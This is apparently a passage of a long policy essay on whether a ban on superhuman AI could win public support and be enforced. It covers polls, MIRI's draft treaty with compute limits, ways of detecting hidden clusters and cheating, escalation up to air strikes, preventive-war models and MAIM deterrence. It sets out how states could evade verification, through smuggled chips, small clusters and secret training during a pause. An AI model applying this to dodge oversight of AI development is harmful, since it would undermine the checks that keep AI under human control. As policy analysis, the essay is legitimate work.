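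The Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, later put the number of signatories at over 50,000. By mid-2026 the Future of Life Institute listed 134,015, or about one in 60,000 people worldwide. The list is evidence that people with very different politics can agree on this demand, but it doesn't measure how common the view is, because opponents had nothing to sign. Signing also doesn't make someone a Terran, since a person who longs for artilects but wants proof of safety first could consistently sign.

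Religious, labour and local opponents mostly have other concerns. The Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025) comes closest to attacking Cosmism when it calls it idolatry to put a man-made object in God's place, but it accepts AI as a tool. American film and television writers went on strike for almost five months in 2023, partly over AI, and won rules on how studios may use it.

Seven in ten Americans expect AI to cut jobs, according to Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026), shares this worry and pictures self-driving trucks running on the interstate day and night. Capping AI capabilities near the human level would not help him, because a machine can drive a truck with capabilities far below that cap.

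In the ABC poll, 72 percent opposed a new data centre in their own community and 66 percent opposed new ones anywhere in the country. The gap is small, so local noise and water use probably do not explain most of the opposition. However, people who vote against a data centre can still disagree about artilects.

### Lecture audiences and polls

At the end of his talks, de Garis asked his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction. The results ranged from 60–40 in favour to 60–40 against. He had first expected only about 10 percent to take the Cosmist side, and representative polls have come closer to that guess than to his audiences' votes. People who attend a lecture by a brain builder are probably keener than most on building artilects, and his question allowed only a yes or a no.

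The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports a poll that offered intermediate answers. Only 5 percent wanted superhuman AI as quickly as possible, while 64 percent wanted none until it was proven safe and controllable, or none ever. For "expert-level" AI, 17 percent said never and another 40 percent wanted to wait for proof of safety. That 17 percent is the closest these polls come to counting Terrans, and it is far below the majority de Garis expected.

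FLI campaigns for a ban, so its reading of the results calls for some caution. Its president, Max Tegmark, said that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence" (Fortune, 2025). He appears to have counted everyone who did not choose the fastest option, including people who want ordinary regulation.

The wording of the question also matters. In 2023 Rethink Priorities estimated from a fairly neutral question that 51 percent of Americans supported a pause on AI research and 25 percent opposed it. With YouGov's versions of the question, 58 to 61 percent were in favour. *Americans Overwhelmingly Support Pro-Human Principles on AI* (2026) describes a February 2026 poll in which the Future of Life Institute asked likely voters to choose between opposing statements. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) puts support for prohibiting superintelligence for now at 69 percent.

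Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) appeared on 10 September, almost two weeks before Sanders introduced the bill. The voters must have been responding to a description of the bill, and few can have considered its 20-year prison terms.

De Garis expected accidents to turn the public against the machines, but the attacks of summer 2026 seem to have changed public opinion little. In February, 63 percent of respondents said AI was advancing too quickly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent said the same in an AP-NORC poll in late September. The comparison is rough, because 16 percent of Pew's respondents were unsure, while AP-NORC recorded hardly anyone without an opinion.

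Public opinion had already shifted without a disaster. Zhang (2019) found "mixed support" among Americans for developing high-level machine intelligence. AI Impacts' *The public supports regulating AI for safety* reports that the share of Americans who thought AI could eventually threaten human existence rose from 44 percent in 2015 to 55 percent in 2023.

Rivalry with China complicates these results. When Fox News asked voters in December 2025 to choose, eight in ten preferred careful development and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans think the United States must develop AI faster than China. It also found that they want to slow AI development, though very few want to stop it completely. Both results can be right, because many people want to develop AI carefully and stay ahead of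 China, and they rank the two only when a poll forces them to choose.

| Poll | Date and sample | Question, in substance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis's lecture audiences | Up to 2008, whoever attended | Build artilects despite the risk of extinction? | From 60–40 for to 60–40 against |
| Future of Life Institute | Sept–Oct 2025, 2,000 US adults | When, if ever, to develop superhuman AI? | 64% when proven safe, or never; 5% as fast as possible |
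| Fox News | Dec 2025, US voters | Careful development, or rapid to stay ahead of China? | About 80% careful, 20% rapid |
| Pew Research Center | Feb 2026, US adults | How fast is AI advancing? | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly |
| *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* | Feb 2026, 1,004 likely US voters | Choice between opposing statements | 69% for prohibiting superintelligence for now |
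| Labow (AP-NORC) | Sept 2026, 2,140 US adults | How fast is AI developing? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| The Pulse of NH (ABC, Washington Post, Ipsos) | Oct 2026, 2,545 US adults | Is AI good or bad for society? | 57% bad, 42% good |

These polls cover only the United States, but de Garis expected the dispute to divide all of humanity. In an Ipsos survey cited in Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025*, 83 percent of respondents in China thought AI products did more good than harm, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The Chinese sample was more urban and educated than the country as a whole, but the gap is so wide that this probably does not explain all of it.

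### Why a state might keep building

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, a paper for a 1993 NASA symposium, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge argued against relying on bans. He thought progress towards superhuman machines would continue even if every government understood and feared the threat. All advances in automation bring such large economic or military advantages, he wrote, that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

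De Garis used the phrase "military momentum" for a similar argument, that neither the American nor the Chinese armed forces can risk falling behind the other. In 2001 he expected military research to spill over into commerce, as it had for a century. Instead, companies have mostly developed the leading AI models for general sale, and the armed forces have become customers. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

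A government can even want fewer limits on AI use than a builder does. In February 2026 the US Department of War, as the Pentagon now calls itself, gave Anthropic an ultimatum to lift its restrictions on military use. The company refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

De Garis concluded from such pressure that defence departments would adopt Cosmism. But generals want weapons that obey them, so the military case for building these machines gets weaker as loss of control becomes more likely. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that people rather than AI should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither had to give up much, because neither army was asking for a machine that could start a nuclear war.

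### Fear of the rival and fear of the machine

A small calculation shows when fear could change what states do, which Vinge assumed it would not. Suppose two states each decide whether to build a superhuman machine. A state gains W if it alone builds the machine and keeps control, and loses L if it loses control, which happens with probability p. If neither builds, both get zero.

A state whose rival has stopped can expect (1 − p)W − pL from building, where p is the chance of losing control, W is the value of winning, and L is the harm from losing control. This is positive only if p is less than W/(W + L). If losing control is nine times as bad as winning is good, p must be below 1/10. Common Dreams reports that Hinton puts the chance of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20 percent. A government that accepted his estimate and these values would expect no gain from building if the chance were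 10 percent, and a loss if it were higher.

If the rival keeps building, however, the first state faces the danger whether or not it builds too, and by staying out it also risks domination. It will usually build, unless a race would make the machines much more dangerous. So two frightened states would both prefer that everyone stopped, but neither would want to stop first. Vinge is right unless the states can trust or check on each other and fear the machine enough to stop.

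Much of the dispute in Washington is over the value of p. Trump treats the danger as a hoax, so he has every reason to race. Sanders cites Hinton and wants to stop. Voters are closer to Sanders on the danger. In the ABC poll, 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction from AI, and 66 percent said the federal government was not doing enough to regulate it.

Neither party has gained much trust from voters for its position on AI. In April, Americans were about evenly split on which party they trusted more. By October, Democrats led by 26 percent to 19, but 49 percent trusted neither. According to the Los Angeles Times, about eight in ten people think it highly important to keep AI under human control, but many also value other goals governments have for AI. Most say growing the economy is highly important, and slightly under half say the same about competing with China.

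### Helping one's own builders and hindering another's

American chip policy shows how a government can fear a rival's AI and still promote its own. In August 2022 Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act, which provided about $52 billion for the American chip industry. Two months later, the Commerce Department barred sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, citing their military uses. Nvidia designed slightly weaker chips that it could still sell there, and in 2023 the department tightened the rules to cover those too.

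The Trump administration then showed how revenue can compete with security. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had made for China. By August it had agreed to allow them in return for 15 percent of the revenue. In December Trump said Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to approved Chinese customers if the government got 25 percent.

Unlike the embargo that de Garis predicted, these controls came from a country encouraging its own companies to build as fast as they could. The controls have had some effect. Liang Wenfeng, founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his problem, but the chip embargo was. The controls also gave China a reason to develop its own chips, and they probably make a joint halt harder to negotiate, since Beijing could easily see an American proposal to stop as another attempt to hold it back.

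### Money in elections

In August 2025 Andreessen's investment firm, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and other backers launched Leading the Future, a political fund that favours a single, light set of federal rules over separate state laws. It reported raising $125 million that year. *The New York Times* reported in February 2026 that Meta had committed $65 million to its own political committees. The same month, Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want stronger safeguards.

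In these early figures, from well before the November election, opponents of stricter rules had more than nine times as much money as supporters. But the largest known donors on both sides were builders or their investors, and they were fighting over rules much weaker than a capability ceiling. The first politician Leading the Future set out to defeat was Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act. Anthropic's money went to candidates who would keep laws like that one, which allow Anthropic to go on building.

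## Could a ban on building be enforced, and with how much force?

Two states that both fear superhuman machines will stop building them only if each can check on the other. Such checks are probably possible now, because training a leading model takes thousands of scarce chips in buildings that are hard to hide. They would become less reliable as builders learned to do more with fewer chips. Governments would then have to restrict the research itself or monitor far more people and computers. They would also need a way to deal with a country that refused to comply, and the most detailed proposal allows military strikes as a last resort.

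In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues set out this proposal as a full treaty with a commentary. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. Their treaty would delay superintelligence until someone could build it safely, which they think might take decades. They admit that the political will does not exist yet.

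### What the draft treaty would forbid

The draft limits training compute, although its writers would rather limit capability, as de Garis's ban does. They chose compute because nobody can confidently predict what a model will be able to do before training it. The draft sets three thresholds:

- Anyone may train a model with less than 10^22 operations without asking. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a builder needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector at the site, and may use only methods on an approved list.
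- Nobody may train a new model with more than 10^24 operations, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
- Nobody may use more than 10^23 operations to train an existing model further.

These limits are low. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the treaty would have forbidden it. The EU requires extra testing only starting at 10^25. By mid-2025, builders had trained between 50 and 100 models above the draft's limit. The treaty would let people keep using those models but not improve them much. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, keeps all three numbers.

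The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips to be in a registered, monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and, at a realistic but optimistic speed, perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 operations in 7.3 days and 10^24 in two years, so the forbidden training run would be too slow to be practical on an unregistered cluster.

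Governments would have 120 days to find and register every larger cluster. They would then update the register at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The 120-day deadline looks unrealistic, since the search for clusters of 16 to 100 chips is expected to take two years, according to an appendix to the draft.

Limits on compute would not be enough on their own. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that models would keep improving through better data and algorithms even under a low cap. The draft agreement therefore restricts research that would make general models much more capable, make training much cheaper, allow training across scattered small clusters, or produce better AI chips. An international technical body would decide which of this research to monitor and which to ban. Signatories could not fund, teach or publish banned research.

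The United States and China would run the treaty through a council that acts only by consensus. If the council had credible evidence of a hidden project, it could order an inspection, and the country concerned would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours. The draft allows up to 20 such inspections per country each year. But the consensus rule would let either the United States or China veto an inspection of its own sites.

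The draft relies on spies and informers to fill this gap. Both countries would run their own intelligence efforts and promise not to obstruct each other's satellites. Signatories would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families.

### What inspectors could see

New chips would be the easiest thing to count. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90 percent of the most advanced processors for AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Two or three companies make most of the special memory these chips need. So inspectors could track nearly every new chip from a handful of factories, though China is developing its own supply chain.

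Existing chips are a bigger problem. Scher and colleagues think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. The table shows their figures on training speed and how hard they think each size of cluster would be to find.

| H100s in one cluster | Time to reach 10^24 operations | How hard to find |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Easy |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Probably easy |
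| 1,000 | 12 days | Unclear |
| 100 | 117 days | Possibly quite hard |
| 16 | 2 years | Hard |

Electricity use explains much of this pattern. An H100 draws 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw 70 megawatts before cooling and need power lines that satellites can photograph. Sixteen draw about 11 kilowatts, roughly as much as a fast home charger for an electric car. Clusters of about 1,000 chips are the most worrying because they could complete a forbidden training run in less than two weeks and might escape notice.

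An inspector who has found a cluster still has to work out what it is doing, because the draft allows running an existing model but prohibits training a large new one. With the methods of 2025, training required chips to exchange data much faster than running a model did, so inspectors could insist on slow cables between them. They could also rerun a sample of an operator's declared work and compare the results. Scher acknowledged in a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (2025), that telling benign from dangerous activity is difficult. Chips that reliably report their own use might take another two to five years to develop. Until then, inspectors would have to be on site or the chips would have to be switched off.

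Satellites cannot detect a new algorithm, so the draft proposes monitoring the people who might invent one. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in risky organisations. This is feasible while there are few such people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend top AI conferences. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) adds that researchers need compute to test their ideas, which would help inspectors notice them.

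But the same paper predicts that AI systems will take over much of this research. Inspectors would then also have to check what people were asking existing models to do, which is harder and more intrusive than checking whether someone is training a new one. In August 2025, the draft said it was not obvious that existing models could help much with forbidden research. A year later, Amodei wrote that AI systems were beginning to help build better ones. By the draft's reasoning, the treaty would already be harder to verify than when MIRI proposed it.

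### How fast a threshold wears out

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls threefold each year. At that rate, if a forbidden result takes 10^25 operations today, it would take 10^25 / 3^t after t years, or about 4 × 10^22 after five years.

A fixed threshold would soon stop working. After about 2.1 years, the forbidden result would take fewer than 10^24 operations, so a builder could reach it in a training run small enough that inspectors may approve it. After 6.3 years, it would take fewer than 10^22, and the builder would not need approval. An unregistered cluster of 16 H100s would need 20 years to produce the result if it started today, but only 30 days if it started five years from now.

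The threefold rate is uncertain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho et al., 2024) estimates that the requirement halves about every eight months, with a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. After five years, the result in the example would take about 2 × 10^21 operations at the fast end of that range and 5 × 10^23 at the slow end, both below the draft's ban. The estimate is based on how well models predict text, so extending it to superintelligence is largely guesswork.

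Progress is also uneven. The transformer, a 2017 network design that most language models use, delivered roughly two years' worth of progress at once. Another invention like it could undermine a treaty with little warning. But *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) found that efficiency had improved much more slowly for small models than for large ones, so a builder with 16 chips would gain less than the example suggests. A ban on research should slow progress further if it works.

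The starting figure matters too, and nobody knows how much compute a superintelligence would take. Training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, and the model was far from superintelligent. At the threefold rate, each extra factor of ten in the starting figure gives governments another 2.1 years.

Governments could respond by lowering the threshold. The head of the treaty's technical body could do so immediately for 30 days, and any extension would need the council's approval. But to keep pace with a threefold annual gain, the limit on unregistered chips would have to fall just as fast, from 16 H100s to about five after one year and to less than one after three. Scher and colleagues accept that this would eventually mean monitoring ordinary people's computers. They doubt that anyone could do that and think it would be wrong to try, which is largely why they propose restrictions on research.

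### Basements and police states

De Garis expected a ban to push democracies towards becoming police states because anyone might build an artilect in a basement. Nobody could do that with present methods, since a single H100 would need about 320 years to perform 10^25 operations. A government enforcing a ban today would have to inspect data centres but not homes. Democracies already accept this kind of inspection. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, keeps two resident inspectors at every commercial nuclear plant.

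Falling requirements count in his favour. If the threefold rate continued for five and a quarter years, one H100 could do the work in a year. A builder would probably need several, because a large model does not fit in one chip's memory. Even so, the equipment would fit in a cupboard, and the police would have to search homes for it or give up enforcing the ban.

The draft would put off that choice by watching several thousand researchers instead of millions of computer owners. This is still a serious restriction, though much less than a police state. A university lecturer could break the law by teaching a more efficient way to train a general model.

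The nearest precedent is American nuclear secrecy. Since 1946, US law has treated information about making nuclear weapons as secret from the moment someone thinks of it, even if that person has never worked for the government. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case. The courts have never settled whether the rule is constitutional. The rule has lasted 80 years without turning the United States into a police state. But it affects few people outside weapons work, whereas companies and universities worldwide study how to train AI models.

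De Garis's claim is therefore wrong about a ban introduced now. It could become right if governments wait until the machines can be built with little equipment, or if they ban large training runs without slowing the research.

### A slower race instead of a halt

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published a rival proposal in July 2026. It would let several companies in several countries keep working towards superintelligence, but slowly and in the open. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the proposal's six authors, told *Axios* that companies should be transparent about "everything but the model weights", so that outsiders could check their work.

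*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) describes the timetable of this proposal, known as Plan A. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when machines matched the best human experts, and resume in 2040. During the pause, inspectors would count chips and audit data centres, and all training would take place in audited clusters.

Gan, an economist, asked how long two countries would have good reason to keep such a pause. In his model, the leading country stops and a rival six months behind secretly continues. If the rival cheats from the start, it needs 12 months to catch up. Most of its early progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, so its progress slows as the gap closes and less is left to learn. Both countries keep adding chips during the pause, doubling their compute every six months, so a rival that begins cheating after two years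 needs only 5.7 months.

With less time to respond, each country has to pay for closer monitoring. Once the catch-up time falls below about 6.9 months, the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth. In Gan's main example, this happens after 18.9 months. If both countries also carried out verified safety research, the agreement could last 25.5 months. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend it to 31.8 months, still short of the 60 months Plan A needs, while doubling the cost would make it unworkable from the start.

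Gan chose these numbers to illustrate the model, and different ones could give a much longer pause. The mechanism is more persuasive, because a growing stock of chips would help anyone who cheats under almost any assumptions. MIRI's draft handles this problem better than Plan A as Gan describes it, because the draft's council could cap how many AI chips factories make each year. But builders would have to give up much less under Plan A, so they might be more willing to accept it.

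### From fines to air strikes

A government can enforce a ban in its own territory by fining or imprisoning builders. It needs stronger measures, such as bombing, only when another government protects the builder. People who argue about enforcing a ban often discuss prison and bombing as if they were the same issue.

| Measure | Target | What MIRI's draft provides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
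| Fines | Companies and researchers | Each country sets penalties that deter | A rich company may simply pay |
| Prison | Individuals | Left to each country, with no length given | Useless if the builder's government approves |
| Seizure | Owners of chips | The council may demand that a violator give up hardware | A state can refuse |
| Sanctions | Countries | Limits on trade, frozen assets, visa bans | Some governments endure them |
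| Sabotage and military action | Sites in another country | A last resort, except in emergencies | Retaliation and war |

The draft's commentary says penalties for forbidden research may need to be severe. It cites the prison terms in the American nuclear secrecy law. A footnote suggests that countries might explore treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The International Criminal Court, which tries such crimes, can impose life sentences.

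A country could leave the treaty with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large chip clusters and its chip-making machines. Other countries could still attack it after it left if it tried to build a superintelligence. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons despite sanctions.

The rules allow a state to use force only under strict conditions. It needs credible evidence, must normally try peaceful measures first, and must limit harm to civilians. It must also explain publicly what it is attacking and why, and stop once the threat is gone. It may not use the attack to take territory or overthrow a government.

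But the draft also presumes that any unauthorised training above its limits is an attempt to build superintelligence. A state could therefore claim grounds to attack a data centre for training a model smaller than DeepSeek-V3. The council would review each attack afterwards, but since it acts by consensus, the United States or China could block a finding against itself.

### The dispute over force

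Yudkowsky made the best-known case for military enforcement in a TIME article in March 2023. Futurism reported that he called on governments to "shut down all the large GPU clusters", the computer farms that train the leading models. He wanted a limit on training compute that would fall as methods improved, with no exceptions for governments or armies. He wrote that if a country outside an international agreement on these limits built a forbidden cluster, others should be willing to destroy it by air strike. He also wrote that nuclear powers should accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs.

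Many readers took this as a call for violence. Yudkowsky explained that he meant force used by states to uphold an international agreement, not attacks by private individuals. He said a country could foresee such force and avoid it by complying. De Garis's forecast includes both state force and private attacks.

Critics object most strongly to the risk of nuclear war. If a strike on a data centre had a 5 percent chance of starting a war that killed a billion people, the expected death toll would be 50 million. Leaving the data centre alone would have the same expected toll if it had about a 0.6 percent chance of killing all eight billion people. Yudkowsky thinks the danger from an advanced training run is far higher than that, so for him the strike is clearly justified. Someone who puts the danger from one data centre at 1 in 10,000 would reach the opposite conclusion. People who also count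 future generations would accept a strike at a lower level of danger, since extinction would prevent those generations from living.

Both sides can agree that a 10 percent chance of extinction from AI is intolerable and still disagree about a particular strike, because that decision depends on how much danger the one site adds. An intelligence agency would have to judge this from outside, where a data centre training a forbidden model looks much like one serving customers. Such judgements have been wrong before, as when the United States and Britain invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that turned out not to exist.

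Supporters reply that a credible threat would rarely need to be carried out, and that states facing such a danger might attack with or without a treaty. With written rules, governments would at least know what to avoid. This reply is most convincing for attacks on weak countries. The United States could not count on China to accept the bombing of a Chinese data centre, even if both had signed a promise not to retaliate.

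The legal basis for striking countries that never signed the treaty is also weak. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the United Nations Charter and calls its strikes "pre-emptive". But Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and training a model is not one. Most such strikes would be preventive, meant to stop a danger that might appear later, and many international lawyers consider preventive strikes illegal. Signatories could consent to strikes in advance, but their consent would not cover countries outside the treaty.

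Opponents also fear that governments would abuse emergency powers. A state that wanted to cripple a rival's economy could claim that a data centre was about to produce a superintelligence and attack it without first trying sanctions. The treaty would also give two governments control over who may own advanced chips and what researchers may publish.

Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse their system, but they think the present course is worse. If a company built a superintelligence that obeyed it, they argue, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in the world. The comparison is fair for anyone who thinks builders can make such a machine obey. Scher and colleagues doubt that builders can, so their main reason for accepting the danger of abuse has to be the risk of extinction.

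Under some proposals, countries would enforce an agreement by shutting down AI infrastructure instead of bombing it. Each country would hold a key to the others' infrastructure and could shut it down by withholding the key. MIRI's commentary mentions a similar option, in which American and Chinese officials install switches that let either country permanently disable the other's chips. Switches would be much safer than air strikes, though either government could also use them in an unrelated dispute. They would work only on chips that both sides knew about, so the two governments would still have to decide what to do about a hidden data centre.

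## Would one state attack another state's AI project?

A government that fears a foreign AI project could act without a treaty by sabotaging or bombing it. No state appears to have done this yet. But states have attacked nuclear programmes since the Second World War to keep rivals from getting the bomb, and political scientists can explain fairly well when states are tempted to do so. By that reasoning, the United States and China, which have the leading AI projects, have strong reasons to leave each other's alone, mainly because both have nuclear weapons. Smaller countries that host data centres have less protection.

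### A promise nobody can enforce

War harms even the winner, so two governments should usually both prefer a settlement that reflects what each would probably gain by fighting. In *Rationalist explanations for war*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) asked why governments sometimes fight anyway. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies two of his answers to superintelligence. One is that both sides hide their true strength and resolve, so they misjudge what a fair settlement would be. The other is that they can find a settlement but cannot trust each other to keep it, which is called a commitment problem.

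Fearon explained preventive war as a commitment problem. A rising state will promise not to exploit its future strength, because it benefits from peace while it grows. Once it is strong, it has little reason to keep the promise, and no court can enforce it. The other state can foresee this and may decide to fight while it still has a decent chance of winning. In Fearon's account, the rival's growth would not cause a war if someone could enforce the promise.

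In an invented example, two states dispute something worth 10 points a year for ten years. In a war now, each would lose 10 points and have an even chance of winning everything, so each can expect 50 − 10 = 40. If they keep the peace for a year, one state will build a machine that raises its chance of winning a later war to 90 percent. That state could then expect 0.9 × 90 − 10 = 71 points from fighting over the remaining 90, so it would never concede more than 19. Even if it gave up all 10 points in the first year, the other state would get at most 29 from peace. The other state therefore does better by fighting now, although both would prefer an even split, worth 50 to each, if anyone could guarantee it.

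If the machine raised its owner's chance to only 60 percent, the owner might later concede up to 46 points. Peace could then be worth as much as 56 points to the weaker state, which leaves room for a deal. Powell (2006) found that the same mechanism, a large and rapid shift in strength, is the source of danger in preventive wars, in attacks meant to gain the advantage of striking first, and in disputes over things that themselves confer power.

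In de Garis's forecast, a very fast climb to superhuman intelligence would leave no time for an artilect war, but it would also make an attack by a rival state more tempting, provided the rival's government noticed the climb in time.

### When would an attack pay?

A threatened state also has to consider whether an attack would work and what it would cost. Let q be the chance that the rival succeeds in building the machine, L the loss to the threatened state if it does, π the chance that an attack prevents this, and c the cost of attacking, including retaliation. An attack pays if

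π · q · L > c

Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the numbers below are only illustrative. Suppose L = 100, π = 0.5 and c = 20. If q = 0.3, an attack saves 0.5 × 0.3 × 100 = 15 on average, which is less than c. If q = 0.6, it saves 30 on average, which is more than c. The break-even point is q = 0.4.

Mistaken intelligence can therefore start a war. If analysts report 0.6 when the true figure is 0.3, the state attacks and loses 5 points more than it saves. If they report 0.3 when the true figure is 0.6, the state holds back and misses a gain of 10 points.

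A government can also attack because it is unsure. Suppose its analysts think q is equally likely to be 0.3 or 0.7. The average is 0.5, so an attack saves 25 points, for a net gain of 5, despite a 50% chance that it is a mistake. If the government could wait for better intelligence and attack only if q turned out to be 0.7, it would gain 7.5 on average. But if the rival used the time to protect its project and π fell to 0.4, waiting would yield only 4, less than the 5 from attacking immediately. A government that expects its rival's project to become better protected may therefore attack on poor evidence.

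Nuclear weapons change the calculation far more than better analysts could. Suppose losing the race counts as a loss of 100, and an attack brings a 5 percent chance of a nuclear war ten times as bad. This adds 0.05 × 1,000 = 50 to the expected loss from attacking, raising it from 20 to 70. Even if the rival were certain to succeed, the attack would prevent an expected loss of only 50, so it would never be worthwhile.

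### How much would a rival's machine threaten?

Fearon returned to the subject thirty years later in a chapter of Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025). He argued that human-level or even superhuman AI would not free a state from the threat of nuclear retaliation. To attack a well-armed nuclear state safely, a state with such AI would have to find and destroy every submarine, mobile launcher and hidden warhead at nearly the same moment, using a plan it had never tested. Otherwise it would need an almost perfect defence, which its opponents would have many ways to get around.

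Fearon compared war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of disaster, so a weak state that cares more can hold out. North Korea, for example, has a tiny economy, yet the United States has been unable to make it give up its nuclear weapons. If Fearon is right, a rival building such a machine first would harm a nuclear-armed state much less than people fear. In the example above, halving L to 50 raises the break-even value of q from 0.4 to 0.8.

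Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher formerly at OpenAI, takes the danger more seriously in the same volume. The Cold War powers had years to develop ideas about deterrence and set up ways of talking to each other, whereas AI could change the situation within weeks or months. A government that thought its rival was about to neutralise its nuclear weapons might feel it had to strike first, even with incomplete information. This would be preventive war, because the danger would not yet have appeared, though Brundage calls it pre-emptive.

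Fearon and Brundage could both be right, Fearon about the weapons and Brundage about the leaders, because leaders act on what they believe. Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash of the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation, found in *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI* that the risk of such a war depends heavily on what leaders expect from AI. The newsletter Import AI pointed out that people who convince officials of AI's enormous power may also make them more willing to attack.

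Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, expect most officials to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they have concrete evidence. This would leave governments badly prepared for machines that escape control, but also less likely to bomb a rival's AI project. Rendall and his colleagues find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over apparently harmless activity. They think this could change if the rival's AI systems were visibly improving themselves at great speed. Governments have taken such risks before, as the United States did in 1962 over Soviet missiles in Cuba.

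Most of these writers imagine a state that fears its rival. De Garis's Terrans fear the machine itself, whoever owns it. That fear gives a state a less consistent reason to attack, because a government that bombs a foreign project while building its own machine removes only part of the danger. To remove the rest, it would have to stop its own builders too, and it could then offer its rival a joint halt instead of going to war.

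### Could a leading state reassure its rivals?

If a state attacks because it cannot trust a rival's promise, the remedy is to make the promise more believable. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) examines how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. It could, for instance, make public pledges that would be embarrassing to break, or set up institutions that make it harder to order an AI attack on another country.

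Measures to reassure a rival face two serious obstacles. The gains from domination could be so large that the consequences of breaking a pledge would seem minor, since a country that no longer needs allies has little reason to care about its reputation. Intentions can also change. A new president may want what the last one rejected, and the prospect of overwhelming power may change what leaders want. These measures probably could not reassure a rival that was certain the United States would soon be able to destroy it and would want to.

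Real governments are much less certain. A rival may doubt that AI can bring such an advantage, that the United States will get it first, or that it would last. Partial reassurance might then be enough to prevent an attack. In the first example under the formula, a government that puts q at 0.45 would attack, but one that puts it at 0.35 would not.

Companies complicate the task because foreign governments may see them as part of the state. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers repeatedly treated AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go-playing program, as evidence of American national power. A private builder could therefore frighten a foreign government even if the US government had planned nothing.

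### Deterrence by sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the company Scale AI, proposed to rely on threats instead of trust. They called the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the "mutual assured destruction" of the Cold War. Their argument has five steps:

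1. A state that alone had superintelligence could dominate all others, and a state that lost control of one could endanger everybody.
2. Rivals would find either outcome intolerable.
3. AI projects are relatively easy to sabotage.
4. Rivals would therefore disrupt any bid for dominance, starting with spying and covert sabotage and going as far as physical attacks on data centres if necessary.
5. Every government can foresee this, so none makes the bid.

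*Superintelligence Strategy* concerns a machine that surpasses people in every strategically important field, according to Delaney's summary in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*. The paper claims that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already describes the position of the leading states. It also recommends that governments make MAIM more stable by agreeing on the order in which they would escalate, building large data centres away from cities, and allowing inspections to reduce false alarms.

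Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is less like Cold War deterrence than its name implies. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after an obvious attack. Under MAIM, it has to attack first, in peacetime, based on its spies' judgement of a rival's AI. A threat to start a war over another state's research is much less believable than a threat to retaliate after losing a city.

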